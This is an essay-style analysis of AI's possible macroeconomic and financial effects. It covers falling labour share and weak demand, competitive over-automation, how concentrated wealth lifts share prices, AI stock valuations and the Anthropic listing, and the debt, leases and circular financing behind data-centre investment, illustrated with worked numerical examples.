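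In the bottleneck, growth and interest rates rise at first, much as they would in a lasting boom, so lenders could make long-term loans to companies and investors based on profits that later disappear.

### When interest rates cannot fall far enough

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, ask what a central bank could do about weak demand. In their model, workers spend everything they earn. Capitalists, the richest tenth of households, own all the capital and value wealth for its own sake, like the top earners in Kumhof's model. AI raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent and could raise output by 10 percent in the long run.

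If the central bank keeps inflation-adjusted interest rates unchanged, the economy shrinks. When capital's share of income rises from 40 to 43 percent, output falls to 40/43 of its previous level, a drop of about 7 percent. Capitalists' income does not change, but workers' income falls by almost 12 percent because they get a smaller share of a smaller total. Firms also invest less than they otherwise would, so the economy loses some of the capacity AI could have added. Each firm is right to automate given what the others do, but together they reduce everyone's sales.

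If the central bank instead sets rates so that everyone who wants work has it, the same technology produces a boom. The natural rate first rises, because firms invest heavily in automation, and then falls below its starting point as that investment slows and workers' weaker spending begins to matter. Fornaro and Wolf note that this fits a finding by Sophia Cho and John Williams of the New York Fed that the labour share and the natural rate have historically moved together, though ageing populations and foreign savings have also pushed rates down.

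Early in the boom, firms need fewer people for the tasks they have automated, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut nominal pay, so prices have to rise. If the central bank prevented this inflation, unemployment would rise instead.

Later the central bank may face the opposite problem, a liquidity trap, in which people spend too little even after it has cut its rate as far as it can. In Fornaro and Wolf's main example, the interest rate on safe bonds starts at 0.5 percent after inflation, and the lowest possible rate is zero. The natural rate, at which spending would match what the economy can produce, falls below zero, and demand, jobs and investment stay too low in the long run.

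That result depends on how close interest rates start to their floor. A rough calculation from the model's settings gives a fall in the natural rate of a little under one percentage point. A central bank that kept inflation at 2 percent could cut its rate to zero, or about −2 percent after inflation, which would be low enough in this example. A larger shift of income, a lower starting rate or lower inflation would bring the trap back. Fornaro and Wolf say that they are not predicting a slump, and that faster long-run growth from AI could raise demand instead.

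Interest rates can also be low when an economy is growing fast. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AGI (AI that can do most human work) raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 percentage points. A central bank in that economy would have little room to cut rates, even during the boom.

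### Why firms may automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competition prevents firms from holding back on layoffs, even when those layoffs shrink their own customer base. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the cost savings but loses only a fraction of the worker's spending, because the worker also bought from its rivals.

Let w be the wage and c the cost of having AI do the same task, so a firm saves s = w − c. Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost income from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income in this industry. The industry then loses sales of

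ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

for each task it automates. With N equal firms, the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, at a rate k, so a firm stops when it has automated a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks. If all the firms decided together, they would stop at (s − ℓ)/k.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1. Automating a task saves 0.7 and reduces the industry's sales by 0.35. The formulas give the results below.

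| Firms in the industry | Tasks automated | Change in profit per $100 of original wages | Income lost by workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +$6.10 | 25% |
| 2 | 53% | +$4.60 | 37% |
| 7 | 65% | +$1.60 | 46% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 49% |

In the most competitive industry, firms replace twice as many people as they would if they acted together, and their profits are no higher than before they automated. An agreement to hold back would not last, because each firm earns more by automating, whatever the others do. Neither a basic income for everyone nor a tax on profits changes this incentive, though the basic income raises sales. A tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose, 0.30 in the industry with seven firms, brings automation back to 35 percent.

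If Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model is right, profits would fall furthest short of expectations in industries with many small competitors, and loans to those firms would be riskier than expected. Ordinary automation should raise profits, so this pattern would distinguish the two effects. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs large enough to produce the effect have not happened.

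The model covers a single industry, which limits what it can show about a whole economy. Money that owners do not spend on, say, customer-support software may go to restaurants or builders, whose workers spend it again. Output in the basic version is also fixed, so weaker demand only lowers prices, and buyers get the same goods for less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that modeling a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry also cut sales in others. They also find that automation falls only slightly when owners spend part of their profits in the industry. With seven firms and owners who spend 40 percent of their profits there, it falls from 65 to about 62 percent.

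### Why the gap may not open

For now, AI is adding to demand. Aldasoro and colleagues put US spending on data centres and factories for computer equipment at 0.8 percent of GDP. At the spending rates in the opening example, that would offset a 1.6-point fall in the labour share. The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the first chapter of its annual report, cites estimates, close to Slok's, that AI added about a percentage point to US growth in 2025. Some of this spending goes abroad, since the United States imports much of the equipment from Asia.

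Investment can make up for a permanent shortfall in spending only if it stays high permanently. The industry expects global spending on AI infrastructure to rise from $500 billion a year to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030, so its support for the economy could grow for several years. But the canal, railway, electrification and dotcom booms all ended with investment falling back and the economy in recession. If AI succeeded, the end of construction would reveal any shortfall that the investment had been covering, while if AI disappointed, the shortfall would come from weaker spending by companies and shareholders.

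Cheaper goods could also make up for lower pay. Capital Economics, a consultancy, points out that when AI replaces a middleman such as a travel agent, customers save what the agent used to earn and can spend it on something else. If AI raised output in the example from 100 to 120, workers with a 50 percent share would get 60, as much as before. This would protect living standards but not close the gap between household spending and output. Households would buy 0.9 × 60 + 0.4 × 60 = 78, and other buyers would have to buy the remaining 42, still 35 percent of output. Cheaper goods also do little to help workers make fixed mortgage payments when their pay in dollars has fallen.

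Owners might spend more than the example assumes. If they spent 0.6 of their income instead of 0.4, the fall in the labour share would remove 3 units of consumption instead of 5. Shareholders already spend more when they feel rich, particularly in the United States, but a crash would end that extra spending. The rich may also save a larger share of their income as they get richer, which is the assumption behind both *Indebted Demand* and Fornaro and Wolf's model.

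Analysts at the investment firm Citadel think a lasting shortfall is very unlikely. Their conditions for one, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026), include much faster adoption, near-total replacement of workers, hardly any offsetting investment, no limits on computing power and no response from governments. Some of these look too strict, since Fornaro and Wolf's model produces a slump when the labour share falls by only 3 points, even with investment free to respond. But the model assumes that the central bank holds its interest rate steady, so the condition that matters most is the lack of a policy response.

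Alex Imas reaches a similar view in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* after working through several models. He concludes that the economy would shrink only under unrealistically extreme assumptions, but that lost wages could hold growth near the bottom of current forecasts, and that governments have tools to counter this.

Central banks seem to have room to cut interest rates, but inflation would make it harder to cut them quickly if jobs began to disappear. In mid-2026 investors expected rates to rise in the United States, the euro area, Britain and Canada because the war in Iran had pushed up energy prices. Fornaro and Wolf's preferred remedy for both inflation and job losses is for the government to pay part of firms' wage bills, funded by a tax on capitalists. The subsidy lowers the cost of hiring, holds prices down and gives workers more to spend. It also reduces investment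 while the economy is at full employment, so its timing matters.

### From weak demand to a crisis

Weak demand develops more slowly than a financial crisis. When labour's share of income falls by a percentage point a year, it lowers spending gradually, and a central bank that meets every few weeks has time to respond. In a financial crisis, lenders withdraw their money within days. Neither Fornaro and Wolf's model nor Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's includes banks or defaults, so neither can produce a financial crisis, however far spending falls.

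Suppose two economies each lose 5 units of spending. In the first, workers have no debts. They buy less, some firms close, and shareholders lose money. In the second, workers owe 50 to banks that hold capital of 4 against those loans. If a fifth of the loans default and the banks recover half of each, the banks lose 5, which is more than their capital, so they need a rescue. Only the second economy has a financial crisis, because its workers were in debt.

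A long period of weak demand can still make balance sheets more fragile, because the low interest rates that accompany it lift asset prices and encourage borrowing. Low rates also leave central banks less room to cut in a crisis. The Federal Reserve lowered its rate by about five percentage points between September 2007 and December 2008, which it could not have done if the rate had started at 1 percent.

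Low rates also make existing debts cheaper to service, so an economy can stay weak for a long time without a crisis. Japan kept its short-term rates close to zero for most of the 25 years after 1999. Its large bank failures came mainly in the late 1990s, from loans made during the 1980s property boom.

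## Concentrated wealth and the price of AI shares

A shift of income to the rich can lift share prices by lowering interest rates. It may also lift them directly, because the rich put more of their wealth into shares than other people do. This matters most for the shock in which AI disappoints, since AI shares can fall further if they have risen further first.

### Why richer shareholders push up prices

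The richest tenth of US households own about 69 percent of household wealth but 87 percent of the stocks. They keep roughly 42 percent of their wealth in shares, compared with 14 percent for everyone else.

Suppose total wealth is 100, of which 33 is in shares, and 1 unit moves from the bottom 90 percent to the top 10 percent. The bottom 90 percent held 0.14 of that unit in shares, and the top 10 percent want to hold 0.42 of it in shares. If companies issue no new shares and both groups keep their usual mix of assets, share prices have to rise by about 1.3 percent for demand to match supply. A shift of 5 units, which would be very large, raises prices by about 6 percent.

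In *The Equity Premium and the One Percent*, Toda and Walsh (2017) model an economy in which investors differ in their tolerance of risk or their optimism. They prove that when wealth moves from someone who holds few shares to someone who holds many, for whatever reason, the share price rises and the equity premium falls. The equity premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets. Richer shareholders don't make companies more profitable, so anyone who buys at the higher price pays more for the same profits and should expect a lower return.

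The result depends on rich and poor people investing differently. In work by Christian Gollier that assumes people have the same tastes and differ only in wealth, inequality can raise or lower the premium, but only slightly.

### A century of tax records

Toda and Walsh tested the idea on US data from 1913 to 2014. The long fall and rise in the top 1 percent's income share could have misled them, so they used the difference between the share with and without capital gains, which has no long-term trend.

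When the gap was one percentage point wider, the stock market's return over safe assets in the following year was about 3.5 points lower. The equation predicts an excess return of about 7 percent when the gap is 2 points and almost nothing when it is 4. It explains only 5 percent of the variation in yearly returns and 17 percent over five years. In other countries since 1969, a one-point rise in the top 1 percent's income share above its trend was followed by returns about 2 points lower. In small, open European economies, the American top 1 percent's share predicted returns better than the local one, probably because foreigners own so much of the stock there.

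High share prices could explain the link between top incomes and poor later returns, because the rich report large capital gains after prices have risen, and high prices are often followed by poor returns whoever owns the shares. Toda and Walsh find that their estimate barely changes when they control for the ratio of prices to dividends or to earnings. They also find the link when they use past changes in estate tax rates to isolate movements in inequality that the stock market did not cause. But estate tax cuts tend to coincide with other policies that shareholders like, so this test cannot fully separate the effect of inequality from the effects of those policies. A 2016 study by John Campbell and others found no relationship between the incomes of the rich and later returns, which Toda and Walsh attribute to differences in how the two studies measure top incomes.

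The evidence supports a modest effect of concentrated wealth on share prices across the market, but nobody has tested whether it raises the price of AI shares in particular.

### How far a small flow can move the market

The effect could be larger if share prices respond strongly to new money. Gabaix and Koijen (2021), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, estimate that moving $1 into the stock market raises its total value by about $5. In the older view, a flow of money with no news behind it should hardly affect prices, because other investors would sell as soon as shares became too expensive.

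Their explanation is that most big investors cannot sell freely, because many funds have to keep a fixed proportion of their money in shares. *The Inequality Multiplier* (Hyland and Khemka, 2026) gives the example of a fund that must keep its mix of $80 of shares and $20 of bonds. If a customer adds $1 and nobody issues new shares, the fund ends up with $21 of bonds, and it is back at 80 to 20 only when its shares are worth $84. An inflow of 1 percent has raised the share price by 5 percent. In practice some investors trade against such moves, and when Hyland and Khemka add them to their model, the effect shrinks but does not disappear.

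To estimate the size of the effect, Gabaix and Koijen needed to identify purchases that were not reactions to news. *Discussion of In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Vayanos, 2020) describes their method, which uses changes in demand specific to individual large investors. The estimate is still controversial, partly because it is so far from what standard models predict.

Even with a multiplier of five, income concentration would raise share prices only slowly. US output is about $32 trillion a year. If 1 percent of it moved permanently to rich households, they might save 40 percent of the money and put half of those savings into shares, about $64 billion a year. Five times that is $320 billion, just under half a percent of the value of large US companies. If a further 1 percent of output moved every year, the effect would reach roughly a quarter of that value after ten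 years. Only successful AI would shift income on that scale. AI shares have surged much too quickly since 2022 for income concentration to be the main cause.

### The loop between share prices and top wealth

Rising share prices also concentrate wealth. *Wealth Inequality and Asset Prices* (Gomez 2024) uses a century of US data to measure how much people at different levels of wealth gain when the stock market rises. A 10 percent return raises average wealth by 4.3 percent, the wealth of the top 0.01 percent by 7.8 percent, and that of the 400 or so richest Americans by almost 10 percent. The top 0.01 percent's share of all wealth therefore rises by about 3.5 percent of its previous level. An earlier study found that the whole top tenth's share rises by only 0.25 percent, so most of the redistribution is within that group.

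If richer shareholders then buy more shares, prices rise again. Hyland and Khemka, who also model this loop, estimate that rigid fund mandates roughly double how much wealth inequality responds to share price movements, and that the effect was stronger in 2023 than in 1989 because wealth was already more concentrated.

The feedback loop between share prices and wealth concentration is weak in the example with the top tenth. A 10 percent rise in share prices lifts the group's share of wealth by about 0.6 points. The group's extra demand then raises prices by another 0.7 percent, and the next round adds less than a tenth of that. The loop amplifies a boom that something else started, but can't sustain one. Gomez's model, in which entrepreneurs at the top hold large stakes in their own firms, has a stronger loop and accounts for about 40 percent of the typical fluctuation in top wealth shares.

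AI shares benefit in particular only if their owners keep their gains invested there. Founders often do, because selling would mean paying tax and giving up control. Index funds, which hold every company in proportion to its market value, also keep shares that have risen. About 38% of the money in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, is now in ten firms. But an index fund that receives new money buys the same fraction of every company, so it doesn't favour AI firms.

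Founders could interrupt the loop by selling shares to spread their risk, and companies could do so by issuing new ones. Higher interest rates could also interrupt it by making bonds attractive again. Disappointing profits would reverse it, because the people with the greatest appetite for shares would lose the most. The wealth gap would close slowly. In Gomez's model, the effect of a single shock on the top 0.01 percent's share of wealth takes about 40 years to shrink to a third, because it fades only as new people reach the top.

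### What a share is worth

In a bubble, people pay more for an asset than its future profits could justify, because they expect to sell it for even more. A high price alone doesn't prove there is a bubble. Investors may expect large profits, and they may be right. They may also accept a low return, and concentrated wealth may be one reason they do.

Suppose a company earns $1 a share and pays all of it to shareholders. Investors require a return of 8 percent a year, so $1 that arrives in t years is worth 1/1.08^t dollars today. They expect profits to grow by 20 percent a year for ten years and by 3 percent a year after that. Adding up today's values of all future payments gives a price of $78. The table shows how the price changes when one assumption changes.

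| Growth for the first ten years | Return investors require | Price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | $78 | – |
| 18% | 8% | $67 | −14% |
| 15% | 8% | $53 | −32% |
| 10% | 8% | $36 | −54% |
| 20% | 9% | $63 | −20% |

If profits grow 15 percent a year, they still quadruple in ten years, but the shares lose a third of their value. Prices are this sensitive to growth because about three quarters of the $78 comes from profits more than ten years away, which nobody can check today.

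The last row shows how concentrated wealth could affect share prices. If demand from rich investors had brought the required return down from 9 to 8 percent, the price would have risen by about a quarter with no change in expected profits. The higher price would not be a mistake, but it would depend on those investors staying rich and willing to take risks.

### AI shares in late 2026

Estimates of how much of the stock market depends on AI vary partly with which companies are counted. Goldman Sachs put AI stocks at nearly 45 percent of the S&P 500 in April, according to investingLive's *AI stocks near 45% of S&P 500 weight, Goldman flags rising concentration* (2026). Compare the Cloud's *S&P 500 analysis* put the figure at 62 percent in July, using a list of 218 companies that runs from chip makers to businesses much further from AI. Measuring only the ten largest companies avoids having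 to decide which ones are AI stocks, and the bank Chase puts their share about 10 percentage points above that of the leaders in the dotcom era. The table's world index figures come from Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?*, which argues that many of the newer winners, such as utilities and industrial firms, depend on the same spending on data centres.

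| Group of companies | Index | Share of index |
|---|---|---|
| AI firms, Goldman Sachs's count | S&P 500 | nearly 45% |
| AI firms, broad count | S&P 500 | 62% |
| Ten largest companies | S&P 500 | about 38% |
| Information technology | S&P 500 | 37% |
| All US companies | MSCI All Country World | about 64% (42% in 2010) |
| Ten largest US companies | MSCI All Country World | about 25% |

A pension saver in Europe or Japan with a global index fund has about a quarter of that money in ten American companies. Many people built up this exposure without choosing it. The ECB (2026) attributes about 70 percent of the growth in euro area holdings of US shares between 2015 and 2025 to changes in value and 30 percent to purchases.

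Heavy concentration in a stock index has not always led to a banking crisis. S&P Global's *In the Shadows of Giants* notes that the ten largest companies had a similar weight in the mid-1960s. The United States had no major banking crisis for almost two decades afterwards, although shares did badly in the 1970s.

Prices are also high relative to profits. The CAPE ratio, a common measure, divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years. It reached about 44 in December 1999. In August 2026, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues wrote in *The AI boom*, a post on the European Central Bank's blog, that it was close to its peak again. Because the ratio uses past profits, it overstates how expensive shares are when profits have recently jumped, as they have at the largest AI firms.

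The BIS calculated how fast profits would have to grow to justify current share prices. For the largest US companies, the required growth is well above what they have achieved in the recent past, and often above even the exceptional growth of the technology firms among them. The BIS doubts that they can sustain such growth as they mature. For example, if the ten largest companies grew by 15 percent a year for a decade and the rest by 5 percent, the top ten's share of the S&P 500 would rise from 38 to about 60 percent. The BIS also finds that investors in the largest US stocks now receive much less compensation for risk than before the pandemic.

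### AI laboratories reach the stock market

Until recently, only founders, employees and large private investors could own part of a leading AI laboratory. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock market listing on record. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of the first day (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The shares fell below $83 within a week, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), and the company's value dropped to less than $1.5 trillion. By 4 December the shares were about 45 percent above $83, and the company was worth almost $2.2 trillion.

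Those shares were only about 5 percent of the company, so a fairly small group of buyers and sellers set the value of everyone's stake. Listing can spread ownership, since pension savers can now buy shares, but it also lets early owners turn their paper wealth into cash, usually after a wait of some months.

New shares also take money that could have bought existing ones. The $81 billion raised by Anthropic is about 0.1 percent of the value of the S&P 500. If new shares affect prices as strongly as Gabaix and Koijen think flows do, the sale would have pushed the market down by about 0.6 percent, other things equal. The market can easily absorb one listing of this size, but a series of them would test investors' demand for shares. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published the day before Anthropic's listing, has a special feature on the risks from large listings.

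AI shares had already had a volatile year. Scheid (2026) reported that by late February, worries about a bubble had hurt the largest technology companies so much that a version of the S&P 500 giving every company equal weight had gained over four times as much as the standard index. World share prices fell by 9 percent in March after war broke out in Iran, then recovered quickly. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes "repeated swings" between July and November in what investors expected AI companies to earn. So far these swings have done little damage in other markets.

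### Railways and the dotcom boom

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, and by 1850 they had lost about two thirds of their peak value. The railways themselves succeeded and stayed in use. Many buyers had paid only about a tenth of the price at first and owed the rest in instalments, so they had to find more money after the shares had fallen. Economic historians blame Britain's 1847 financial crisis on these instalments, along with a failed harvest and speculation in grain.

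The dotcom boom had less of that hidden debt. The Nasdaq index, which includes most technology firms, fell by 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002 and took about 15 years to recover. Cisco, which made internet equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in 2000. Its profits grew several times over in the following decades, but its shares did not return to their peak until December 2025. Buyers in 2000 were right that the internet and Cisco's business would grow, but they paid too much for the shares.

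### Warnings and the case for current prices

Andersson and colleagues conclude from earlier technology booms, including the railways, radio and the internet, that a correction is likely. Wealth Professional's *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* summarises their two explanations for why prices rise and fall in such booms, one in which investors are overconfident and one in which they are rational. In the rational case, a technology's risks hardly affect the wider economy while it is small, and investors can spread them. Once everyone's income depends on the technology, investors can no longer escape those risks, so they require a higher return. Prices then fall even if the technology works, as in the last row of the valuation table.

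The ECB says in its review that current valuations rest on "very ambitious earnings expectations". It adds that AI companies buy from and invest in one another, which makes it hard to tell how much demand is real. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB sees trouble with financing and competition from cheaper AI models as threats to those expectations.

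The best argument for current prices is that the profits are real. Oninvest's *Fear of lost profits led to inflated valuations of bigtechs, ECB confident* reports that the ECB has acknowledged this. Unlike most dotcom firms, which made losses, today's leaders are very profitable, have fast-growing revenue and don't rely on AI alone. *What's behind the resilience of US equity prices* (Grothe, Manu and Tomov, 2025), an ECB study, attributes the rise in US shares since 2023 partly to strong expected earnings growth from AI, but also to investors' greater appetite for risk.

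These points make a collapse on the scale of 2000 less likely for the largest technology firms, but they don't show that the shares are fairly priced, since Cisco was also profitable in 2000. The argument that these firms have little debt has also weakened now that they are borrowing heavily to build data centres. AI shares seem to be priced for an outcome that is possible, with little allowance for anything worse. Central banks have warned about this for some time without a crash, and their warnings are of little use for predicting when one might come.

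### Crashes, success and measured inequality

A stock market crash would lower measured wealth concentration without making other households richer. By Gomez's estimates, a halving of share prices would cut the top 0.01 percent's share of wealth by about a fifth and that of the 400 or so richest people by about a third. The bottom nine tenths, who hold 14 percent of their wealth in shares, would lose about 7 percent of what they own, compared with 21 percent for the top tenth. A falling wealth share at the top can therefore be a symptom of a financial shock, and regulators would be wrong to take it as a sign of greater safety.

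If AI succeeds, share prices and concentration could stay high for a long time. Retirement Income Journal's *Why Are Stocks So High* describes research that attributes much of the growth in US share prices since the Second World War to a shift of income from workers to shareholders. If AI continues that shift, falling wages could raise profits enough to justify today's share prices.

The competition from cheap models that worries the ECB could also produce a mixture of the two shocks. AI would do much of the work people now get paid for, but its makers would earn little from it because most of the gain would go to customers as lower prices. AI shares and wages would fall at about the same time, hurting both investors and borrowers. The share of wealth held by the richest would fall too.

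## The debt behind AI investment

When AI shares fall, an owner without debts can wait for prices to recover. A borrower has less room to wait, because the debt stays the same size while the asset behind it loses value. Borrowers who cannot repay pass their losses to lenders, who may have borrowed too. AI companies once paid for most of their data centres out of profits but now borrow heavily, so if AI disappoints, many lenders would lose money as well as shareholders. Loans to software companies are at risk if AI succeeds, because it may undercut those companies.

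### Booms with and without credit

Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015), in *Leveraged bubbles*, studied share and house prices in 17 rich countries from 1870 to 2013. They counted a boom as a bubble if inflation-adjusted prices rose more than one standard deviation above the country's trend and then fell by more than 15 percent within three years. That gave 98 bubbles in shares and 41 in houses. They then checked which recessions came with a financial crisis. These are the results since the Second World War:

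| Bubble before the recession | Recessions | With a financial crisis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 2 | 8% |
| Shares only | 37 | 7 | 19% |
| Houses only | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Both | 18 | 11 | 61% |

Most bubbles that involved only shares ended in an ordinary recession. Faster growth in bank lending made a financial crisis much more likely after a bubble in both shares and houses, but made no measurable difference after a bubble in shares alone.

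Jordà and his co-authors also estimated how far output per person lagged behind the path it follows after a recession with no bubble. The table shows the gap five years after the recession began, in percentage points. Fast lending means bank loans grew faster than the country's average during the boom.

| Bubble | Bank lending | 1870–2013 | Since 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Slow | 2.4 | 0.8 |
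| Shares | Fast | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Houses | Slow | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Houses | Fast | 8.5 | 7.5 |

Credit made both housing and share bubbles more costly. But the two estimates for shares since 1948 are too small to distinguish from zero, so the evidence that borrowing makes a bubble worse is much stronger for houses. The credit measure also covers only bank loans. AI companies raise much of their money from bonds and investment funds, so an AI boom that depended heavily on debt could appear in these data as a share bubble with little credit behind it.

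The dotcom crash and the 2008 crisis show that debt can make a crash more damaging to the economy. Investors in Nasdaq companies lost about $5 trillion in the dotcom crash, but US output fell by less than half a percent in the 2001 recession, and unemployment peaked at 6.3 percent. Subprime mortgages, the loans to risky borrowers at the centre of the 2008 crisis, totalled only about $1.3 trillion, yet output fell by about 4 percent and unemployment reached 10 percent. The economy took about three years to regain its earlier size.

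The dotcom boom did have one heavily indebted industry, the telephone companies, which borrowed to lay far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. Several went bankrupt, including WorldCom in 2002. Their lenders lost tens of billions of dollars, but the big banks survived. Data-centre builders resemble those companies more than they resemble the homeowners of 2007.

### Who has borrowed

The five largest hyperscalers will spend over $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings in 2025 and 2026, according to the BIS. That is more than their spare cash can cover. The BIS suggests that they keep spending partly because each expects only a few companies to dominate AI.

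In a textbook model of such a race, each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the winner is expected to earn 100, two companies would each spend 25, leaving 50 for the industry. Four would each spend about 19, or 75 in total, leaving 25. If the prize turned out to be worth only 50 after the companies had spent the money, the industry would break even with two companies and lose 25 with four. The BIS finds the same pattern in its own model, which includes debt. The industry gains less as companies spend more, and it can lose money if AI is half as productive as expected.

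Borrowing for AI made up about 31 percent of the bonds that creditworthy nonfinancial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. These figures come from the Federal Reserve's November report, as summarised by 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*. The Bank of England's figure is 8 percent, mainly because it counts only hyperscalers' bonds and compares them with a larger total.

Other estimates come from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026). These estimates overlap, so they can't be added together.

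| What the estimate counts | Amount | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' AI bonds issued in 2026 | over $305 billion | Bank of England (Morningstar) |
| All AI-related debt issued in 2026, to October | over $680 billion | Federal Reserve (樊) |
| Publicly traded AI-related debt outstanding in October | over $1.1 trillion | Federal Reserve (樊) |
| Recorded debt of seven technology companies, mid-2026 | over $800 billion | Federal Reserve (EconoTimes) |
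| Commitments of seven technology companies that do not count as debt | over $3 trillion | Federal Reserve (Lichtenberg) |
| The same for eight companies, including Anthropic | over $4 trillion | ECB (Lichtenberg) |
| Hyperscalers' debts and other commitments together | over $4 trillion | Bank of England (Morningstar) |

Weaker companies have borrowed too, including AI laboratories and the contractors that design and build data centres, according to the BIS. The contractors' finances are much weaker than their customers'. If hyperscalers cut their spending, contractors would lose revenue at once but still owe the same debts. The Bank of England finds that the AI industry, including chip makers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more in the bond market than the British government.

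Some of the money comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. The parties rarely publish the terms, so the total is hard to measure.

### Leases with exit clauses

Most of the trillions in commitments are promises to pay for data centres, chips and computing power in later years. A hyperscaler often signs a lease on a data centre that another company will build. The builder sets up a separate company for the project, which borrows from banks, bond investors or private credit funds against the promised rent. Under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease as a liability until the building is in use.

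The venture building Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana has $27 billion of debt. The debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet because Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, owns 80 percent of the venture. The bonds had a high credit rating, A+, but paid 6.58 percent interest, roughly a percentage point more than usual for that rating. Meta's initial lease lasts only four years. Meta has promised to compensate the owners, up to a limit, if it leaves then and the site has lost value.

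An exit clause matters because the building's debt usually lasts longer than the tenant's commitment to pay rent. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion at 6 percent and repays it in equal instalments over 15 years, and the tenant may leave after five. The developer would still owe $7.6 billion when the tenant left. If another tenant takes over at the same rent, nobody loses anything. But the tenant is most likely to leave when computing power is plentiful and rents are low, which is also when a replacement is hardest to find.

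The commitments are therefore worth less to lenders, and burden the hyperscalers less, than their total suggests. The ECB expects that if earnings disappointed, much of this hidden debt would gradually appear on the companies' balance sheets and lower their credit ratings. Something similar happened faster in December 2007, when Citigroup moved $49 billion of assets from separate companies back onto its own balance sheet.

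### Chips that age faster than the loans

Chips lose value much faster than buildings. Suppose a small cloud company borrows $100 million to buy AI chips and repays it over five years at 8 percent interest, or about $25 million a year. In the first year it rents the chips out for $40 million. If newer chips push the rent down by 10 percent a year, the company can make every payment. If the rent falls by 30 percent a year, it earns $28 million in the second year and just under $20 million in the third, when it still owes $65 million. If it saved its profits from the first two years, it can cover the gap in the third and fourth years but not the fifth.

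So far, shortages of chips and electricity have supported the value of older equipment. They have also led companies to secure supplies with longer contracts, which would cost them more than shorter ones if demand fell.

Chip makers often reassure lenders by guaranteeing a minimum resale value for used chips and paying the difference if prices fall below it. They would have to pay just as their own sales were falling, so the guarantee is weakest when lenders need it.

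### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier gives its customer the money to buy its products. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory spends the $10 billion on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit, but it has $3 billion less cash. It also holds shares in the laboratory, and it can report a further gain if other investors later pay more for those shares. Lichtenberg notes that Alphabet and Amazon have reported such gains on their stakes in Anthropic.

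The arrangement pays off if the laboratory finds enough customers of its own. If it doesn't, the chip maker loses a customer and the value of its shares in the laboratory. Lucent, which made telephone equipment, lent billions of dollars to its customers during the dotcom boom and lost much of it when they failed.

The BIS estimates that circular deals account for a sizeable share of the industry's financing and expected revenue. It also warns that some borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender, a problem lenders might discover only after a default.

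### Following one loss

Suppose a developer is building a data centre for $12 billion, using $2 billion of its own money and $10 billion borrowed from a private credit fund. The fund raised $6 billion from investors, half of it from a life insurer, and borrowed the other $4 billion from a bank. The hyperscaler that had contracted to use the building cancels before it opens, and the developer can't find another tenant. The fund takes over the building and sells it. Any losses fall first on the developer, then on the fund's investors, and finally on the bank.

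| Sale price | Developer loses | Insurer loses | Fund's other investors lose | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $2 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $7 billion | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 0 |
| $5 billion | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 0 |
| $3 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |

The bank loses money only if the building sells for less than a third of what it cost. That is good protection, and a real fund would also spread its losses across many other loans. But the bank may have lent to the insurer and the contractors as well, so several of its borrowers could get into trouble at once.

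A credit squeeze could begin before the bank lost anything. Investors who see the fund's losses may ask for their money back. The BIS reports that some private credit funds for individual investors sold assets this year to meet such requests, even though their rules did not require them to meet them. A fund that has to return money stops making new loans, and the insurer may stop investing in similar funds. The companies that lose credit would mostly be small and medium-sized firms with no connection to AI, and such firms employ a large share of workers.

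### Shares bought with borrowed money

Investors can also borrow to buy AI shares. Suppose a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for wealthy clients and institutions, buys $100 million of shares with $20 million of its own money and $80 million of loans. If the shares fall by 10 percent, they are worth $90 million and the fund still owes $80 million, so it has lost half its own money. To get back to its original ratio of debt to its own money, it has to sell $40 million of shares. If many funds do this at once, prices fall further and force more sales.

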